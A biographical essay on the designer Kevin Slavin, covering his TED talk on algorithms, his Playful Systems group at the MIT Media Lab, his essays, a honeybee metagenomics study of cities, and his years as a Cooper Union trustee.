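The BBC gave the talk some of its earliest wide coverage in August 2011, in Jane Wakefield's article *When algorithms control the world*. Wakefield repeated the three-microsecond figure and blamed Amazon's own software for the price of the book. She described the selling program behind the Flash Crash, then said no one had ever pinpointed what happened. She did make one useful check by asking Epagogix about its influence on films. Its chief executive, Nick Meaney, said that studios made films for many reasons and that it would be an exaggeration to say his company dictated them. On the technology site Slashdot, the reader MTCicero called the article "interesting if not apocalyptic" and wished it had said more about the benefits of algorithms.

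Slavin disliked the article and complained to Walker that the BBC had replaced his word "shaping" with "controlling", which he said was not what the talk was about at all. He was worried that machines were "kind of dumb" and that people accommodated them, not that machines would become too smart.

His best example was from a Tesco self-checkout in London, where he was trying to buy beer. The till required proof of his age, so an employee scanned a barcode stuck to the back of his own hand. The employee had already judged that Slavin was old enough, but had to enter that judgement in a form the till could read. Slavin also noticed that he said "yes" to voice-recognition systems in a way he would never say it to a person, and that websites were publishing articles written for Google's search algorithm more than for readers.

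These examples make his case better than the Flash Crash does, because they don't depend on anything mysterious. But the BBC had some grounds for its reading. Slavin said in the talk that nobody had "any control" during the crash, and TED had promoted the talk as being about a world "increasingly controlled by" algorithms. The blog Computational Legal Studies carried that description on 24 July, a month before the BBC article.

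Slavin made a related complaint about screens in "Reality Is Plenty", a 2011 essay against augmented reality for the "Talk to Me" exhibition at MoMA. Advertising agencies that hadn't understood the technology in 2004 were now calling to ask for it, and he thought they had too much faith in it. Yelp's app, for example, let people find a laundromat by holding up a phone and turning around, which was harder than looking at a map. He argued that a phone is powerful because it connects people to things elsewhere, whereas "what's in front of you is already in front of you". He preferred Crow's Flight, an app by two former students that gave the direction and distance to an address. Walker countered with apps that show historical images of a place or buildings that were never built, but Slavin conceded little. He saw no direct connection between the essay and the TED talk, but said both had grown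 out of the questions behind Area/Code.

Scholars soon questioned the broader habit of talking about algorithms as if they ruled the world. After a conference at New York University, Musiani wrote in *Governance by algorithms* (2013) that researchers still had to assess how far this was true. In *Thinking critically about and researching algorithms* (2014), Kitchin argued that most algorithms are parts of large systems that many people build and keep changing. He warned against studying the code without the companies, laws and money around it.

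Neither mentions Slavin, but Kitchin's argument applies to him. Slavin had described Netflix's system as "one piece of code with one idea about you", and ended by comparing algorithms to nature. That comparison makes it easy to forget that a company chose to dig the trench and that traders paid to use it. At Microsoft in 2010, Slavin had asked who gets to paint the city, a question closer to what these scholars wanted to know.

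Slavin's TED talk found a large audience. TED's page showed 4,350,502 views in April 2024. The Cooper Union reported 10 million that year, a figure that may include views on other sites. In March 2015, NPR's TED Radio Hour devoted a segment to the talk, *Should We Be Wary of Algorithms?*, and added Uber to the list of things that algorithms govern. Teachers used the talk in class. According to Slavin's biography on Edge, it also featured in a 30-second iPad advertisement.

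## Playful Systems at MIT, The Shed and later work, from 2013

After the TED talk, Slavin often gave keynote speeches about algorithms. In 2013 he also co-founded Everybody at Once, a consultancy on how fans of programmes, films and sports behave online. Its clients included BBC America, BBC News, the cable channel Starz and the football club Roma, according to the London Speaker Bureau's biography. The work followed from Starling, Slavin's earlier platform for people watching the same broadcast. On 4 October 2013, five days after the last episode of Breaking Bad, he argued on the New York radio station WNYC that fans' exchanges on social media had become crucial to watching television. Fans had tweeted about the series 100,000 times a day in the run-up to that episode. A month later he returned to the station for a segment about algorithms.

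### Playful Systems

In 2013 the MIT Media Lab, a research laboratory that combines engineering with design and art, appointed Slavin as an assistant professor to start and lead a group called Playful Systems. The group's mission statement, in the Media Lab's *Playful Systems*, uses some of the same examples as the TED talk, such as stock-market trades and film recommendations. Designers usually want such systems to be efficient, easy to use and "transparent", meaning that people forget they are there. Slavin's group instead set out to make games, stories and visualisations that would "seek to delight, not disappear" and would draw attention to hidden systems.

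The Media Lab gave Slavin the staff and students to try out his earlier claim that games could teach "systems literacy". His group, Playful Systems, lists 24 projects, and Slavin is credited on 19, nearly always alongside colleagues or students. Since he ran the group, the credits don't show which ideas were his.

The best known was 20 Day Stranger, a phone app by Slavin, Julie Legault, Taylor Levy, Che-Wei Wang and Tinsley Galyean with the Dalai Lama Center for Ethics and Transformative Values. The app paired two strangers. For 20 days, each received continuous updates about the other's location and activities, and eventually about how the other felt. Neither ever learned who the other was. The makers wanted to know whether this would change how people thought about everyone else they passed during the day, since any of them might be the stranger. Wired named the app, then still unfinished,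 one of the most inspiring ideas of 2014, according to Slavin's biography on Edge. The group's description of the app includes no results.

DeepView was more practical. Gregory Borenstein, Slavin and the chess grandmaster Maurice Ashley wanted to help beginners enjoy top-level chess, where only strong players can see most of the drama. Programmers had spent decades building chess engines to beat people, most famously IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. DeepView used the same kind of calculation to work out which positions a player tends to prefer and who is likely to win. A commentator could then use those numbers to tell a story about the two players. This is the clearest example of the group's mission, because chess engines already did the calculations and the project only had to make them visible.

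Cordon Sanitaire is the only project on the list that credits Slavin alone. It was a location-based game about an epidemic. Once a day, without warning, it began for all players at once. They had 60 seconds to decide whether to help form a quarantine line around an infectious "patient zero" or stay passive, and they could not talk to one another. When time ran out, some players were trapped inside the line. The score depended on how well the group had cooperated. The whole game took two minutes, compared with three hours for a ConQwest chase, but it still made players think about where everyone else was standing.

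### "Tic-Tac-Toe Chicken"

Slavin wrote two essays in these years that explain the thinking behind the group. The first was for Edge, a website that asked scientists and writers one question a year. The 2015 question was what they thought about machines that think. In *Tic-Tac-Toe Chicken*, Slavin (2015) answered by recalling a Chinatown arcade where he spent time in the 1980s while skipping trigonometry class.

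One machine in the arcade had a live chicken inside. A customer entered a move with switches, the chicken walked to the part of its cage that matched a square on the grid, and a lit board showed both sides' moves. As far as Slavin could tell, the chicken could hold anyone to a draw. He saw no grain or other reward, so he guessed that a light electric current under the cage made every square except the right one uncomfortable.

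Slavin thought a machine labelled "Tic-Tac-Toe Computer" would have attracted nobody, because even a crude computer can play the game. People came for the idea of a thinking chicken. If the chicken was not thinking, he asked, why should anyone say that the computer guiding it was? This argument is weak because, if Slavin's guess was right, the computer worked out the moves and the chicken only went where the current let it. The chicken's ignorance of the game is therefore not evidence about whether the computer was thinking.

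His second argument is better. He borrowed a distinction from the physicist David Deutsch between answers, which machines provide, and explanations, which people need. He expected people to keep looking to biological organisms for explanations "for the foreseeable future", partly because machines were not built to give them. DeepView fits this division well, since the engine supplied the numbers and the commentator explained them.

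AI's mathematical proofs of 2026 show that Slavin was wrong to expect that an explanation would have to come from a living thing. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. The conjecture had been open for years, and it implies that for many optimisation problems even a slight improvement on the standard approximate methods is probably out of reach for any fast method. A bare "true" would have been an answer in Slavin's sense, but a proof also gives reasons. According to Aaronson, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had long worked on the conjecture, said that this proof introduces a completely new construction. A machine therefore produced at least the raw material of an explanation. OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a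 proof, so people can now be sure that the conjecture is true without understanding why. Slavin was right that many of them will want to understand why.

### "Design as Participation"

Slavin's second essay, "Design as Participation", was about the people who design software. He published it on 24 February 2016 in the Journal of Design and Science, a new MIT journal that he had helped to found. In it he criticised user-centred design, the practice of building a product around the needs, wishes and shortcomings of its user. The designer Donald Norman had promoted the approach, and it was still standard at large consultancies twenty years later.

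Slavin thought designing around the user made sense when only a person and a computer were involved, but software had since spread into transport, shops and housing. "We are using computers to use the world," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Experientia's *Design as Participation (Beyond User-Centered Design)*. When designers concentrate on the user, they lose sight of everyone else the product affects. Slavin's examples were local shops and the civic life around them, trade unions, and the arrangements that once paid a reasonable number of artists. A taxi app, for instance, can be excellent for passengers, but a usability test won't show how it affects drivers' wages.

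Slavin made the point most briefly with a line about traffic, "you are not stuck in traffic, you are traffic." Each driver in a jam sees the other cars as an obstacle. An app that sends one driver down a side street helps that driver, but if it sends everyone down the same street, it moves the jam to the people who live there. In *Design as Participation* (Downes.ca, 2019), the education researcher Stephen Downes took the line to mean that the people who use a network also help to design it, so designers should plan for this. His own example was a trillion-dollar communication system that people use to send cat pictures.

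Slavin therefore wanted designers to think of "participants" instead of users, and to count themselves among them. His main precedent was the Fun Palace, an arts building that the architect Cedric Price designed in the early 1960s but never built. Price planned it for uses he could not imagine. Slavin went further than Price with the example of a building that its makers could compost instead of demolishing. That building took part in its environment, and people were only one of the systems involved.

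Sympathetic readers found this hard to apply. In Elezea's *Build software to feed the world, not eat it* (2016), a designer who worked in the user-centred tradition responded to Slavin, agreeing that designers should worry less about individual users' success and more about how systems affect one another. But the designer saw no reason to give up basic methods such as usability testing. The designer also called Slavin's closing idea of software that feeds the world "nebulous" and doubted that anyone yet knew how to make it concrete.

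Costa and Teixeira (2020) raised two sharper objections in *Design as Participation*, a set of study notes from the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. They thought Slavin contradicted himself when he moved from people to buildings as participants. This objection has some merit, because he wrote that the systems around us should take centre stage and, a little later, that they have no centre. They also pointed out that a designer has to aim at something and cannot always give everyone equal weight. This objection is more serious, because user-centred design at least offers a rule, even if a selfish one, for settling a conflict between the passenger and the driver. Slavin showed what that rule leaves out but did not offer another.

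### Reading a city's microbes

Several Playful Systems projects used living material. Amino, by Legault and Slavin, was a suitcase-sized kit that let people alter the DNA of bacteria and then look after them like a Tamagotchi, the electronic pet. The largest of these projects was Holobiont Urbanism, which Slavin and Miguel Perez ran with a team of biologists, designers and beekeepers. A holobiont is a plant or animal together with the microbes that live in and on it, and the project treated the city the same way. It used metagenomics, which means reading all the mixed DNA in a sample to identify the organisms that left it.

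Collecting samples by hand across a whole city takes a crowd of volunteers, because a person with a swab covers less than a square metre at a time. After talking to the artists Timo Arnall and Jack Schulze, the team decided to use honeybees to collect the samples. City bees usually forage up to about a mile from the hive and bring back traces of what they pass through. As with the tagged sharks in Area/Code's Sharkrunners, the designers did not control where the animals went. The project first appeared in public at the 2016 Venice Architecture Biennale, as an installation with a "metagenomic beehive".

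Hénaff, Najjar and colleagues published the scientific results seven years later, in *Holobiont Urbanism* (2023). They began with a pilot study of hives at three sites in New York, two in Brooklyn and one in Queens, sequencing DNA from honey, dead bees, swabs of the hive walls and the debris that collects at the bottom. The honey mostly contained one species of bacterium, and the swabs of the hive walls were much the same at every site, probably because bees coat the walls with a resin that kills most microbes. The debris had the greatest variety of species and the largest share from outside the hive, so the team used only debris for the main study, which covered 17 hives: 12 in Tokyo, two each in Sydney and Melbourne, and one in Venice.

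About 53 per cent of the DNA sequences the team could identify came from plants, animals and other multicellular life, and 47 per cent from microorganisms. Each city had a different profile. The Venice sample was full of fungi that rot wood, which makes sense in a city built on wooden piles. Melbourne's was mostly eucalyptus, while Sydney's had little plant DNA but included a bacterium that breaks down rubber. Tokyo's had lotus, wild soybean and a yeast that ferments soy sauce.

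The evidence that these profiles describe whole cities is thin. The Venice profile comes from one hive, which cannot represent the city. The team also collected samples with trays left for a week in Australia and with scrapers elsewhere, and used two kinds of sequencing machine, so some of the differences may come from the methods. The soy sauce yeast is the weakest clue, because the same species had already turned up in the New York honey. It thrives in sugar, and its presence may reflect beehives more than Japanese food.

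The medical result is firmer. In the pooled Tokyo data, the team searched for *Rickettsia felis*, a bacterium that fleas pass to people, and found 28 of the 31 genes that allow it to cause disease, covering on average more than 97 per cent of each gene's length. They then cleaned the trays and sampled again a week later. Some hives no longer showed the genes, but one in the Marunouchi district had more of them than before. Bees can therefore pick up detailed traces of a human pathogen, and those traces can change within a week. The team did not check the result against medical records or sewage tests from the same districts, and the data do not show whether the bacteria were alive or whether anyone nearby was ill.

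Slavin is listed last among the paper's seven authors, the position biologists usually give to the project's leader. Elizabeth Hénaff of New York University is listed first, which usually means she did most of the research. Slavin also took the work to galleries. An exhibition at the Storefront for Art and Architecture in New York, *Microbial Metrics and the Multi-Species City*, included a working DNA sequencing laboratory, according to a speaker biography from Stansberry Conferences.

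### The Cooper Union board

Through most of this period Slavin was also a trustee of the Cooper Union, his old college, during a crisis over tuition. The college had given every undergraduate a full scholarship since 1859. In April 2013 the trustees halved the scholarship for students entering from autumn 2014, according to the Cooper Union Alumni Association's *Announcement from the Board of Trustees introducing tuition* (2013). Slavin had taught at the college and spoken publicly against charging tuition, and alumni put him forward as their representative through a write-in campaign. The board elected him on 18 September 2013 for a four-year term starting that December, according to Cooper Union's *September 2013 Board Report* (2013).

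His first big vote came within weeks. A group of trustees, staff, students and alumni had proposed ways to keep the college free, and the board met on 10 January 2014 to vote on them. The day before, Slavin wrote in a blog post that one result would let "a new, lean, careful Cooper Union" go on without tuition and that the other would end a tradition of more than 150 years. Architect's *Cooper Union Board Votes on Future of Tuition and University* reported that the board, which faced a structural deficit of $12 million, judged the proposals too risky and went ahead with tuition. No report gives the individual votes, but the Cooper Union Alumni Association wrote that Slavin had opposed tuition from his first meeting, so he very probably voted against it.

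In comments over the next year or so, Slavin was frank about how little he could do. In *Commentary by Alumni Trustee Kevin Slavin A'95*, he wrote that the trustees considered tuition settled, and that if the college ever became free again it would be because of outside forces such as the law or new funding. He also admitted that when the board approved a schedule of fees in March 2015, he had not realised that it included an extra charge for students who took more than 19.5 credits in a semester. The administration withdrew the charge after students and alumni protested.

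Slavin was more willing than other trustees to argue in public. In October 2014 the architect Daniel Libeskind, a fellow trustee, wrote to the chair to complain that Slavin had described part of a closed meeting on social media. Libeskind said Slavin should leave the board if he wanted to broadcast his disagreements. Slavin posted the letter online.

The alumni association credits Slavin with an important part in removing the college's president and in reaching an agreement with New York's attorney general. This account is probably generous, since it is a tribute by three of the association's own presidents. But the law did matter, as Slavin had expected. In March 2018, while he was still a trustee, the board voted for a ten-year plan to bring back full scholarships. Artnet News reported in *In a Historic Vote, Renowned Art School Cooper Union Commits to Bringing Back Free Tuition For All*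 that the attorney general's office had approved the plan. Board minutes show that the Cooper Union was keeping to it in September 2025.

Slavin became vice chair in 2015, according to Cooper Union's trustee biography. The Stansberry biography gives 2014 to 2016, but the college's *Letter to the Community Feb. 24, 2017* (2017) still names him as one of two vice chairs. His term could run until 2021 at the latest.

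### The Shed and after

By December 2018 Slavin had left the Media Lab's faculty but remained a research affiliate. By then he was also chief science and technology officer of The Shed, a $500 million arts centre in Manhattan, and the Center for the Humanities' biography still listed him in that role shortly before the building opened in April 2019. He worked with the artistic director, Alex Poots, and the architect Liz Diller while The Shed was being planned, and his responsibilities ranged from the visitor's experience to curatorial work with technologists and scientists. No biography includes his start date or the productions he influenced.

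In December 2018, the journal Issue also listed him as a co-founder of Collective Decision Engines. The name suggests software for group decisions, but no description of the company's work seems to survive.

Slavin had left The Shed by about 2020. The Stansberry biography, from early in the COVID-19 pandemic, describes him as vice president of marketing and communication at Crossover Health, a primary care company, and head of its pandemic task force. This is his last recorded job, and it fits his background, but no other source confirms it. The beehive study appeared in March 2023 but reported work that had begun at MIT years earlier. By June 2026, Cooper Union's *Trustees* no longer listed him.

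He does not seem to have commented publicly on the AI systems of the 2020s. His closest comments are the chicken essay of 2015 and his 2011 remark that machines were "kind of dumb".
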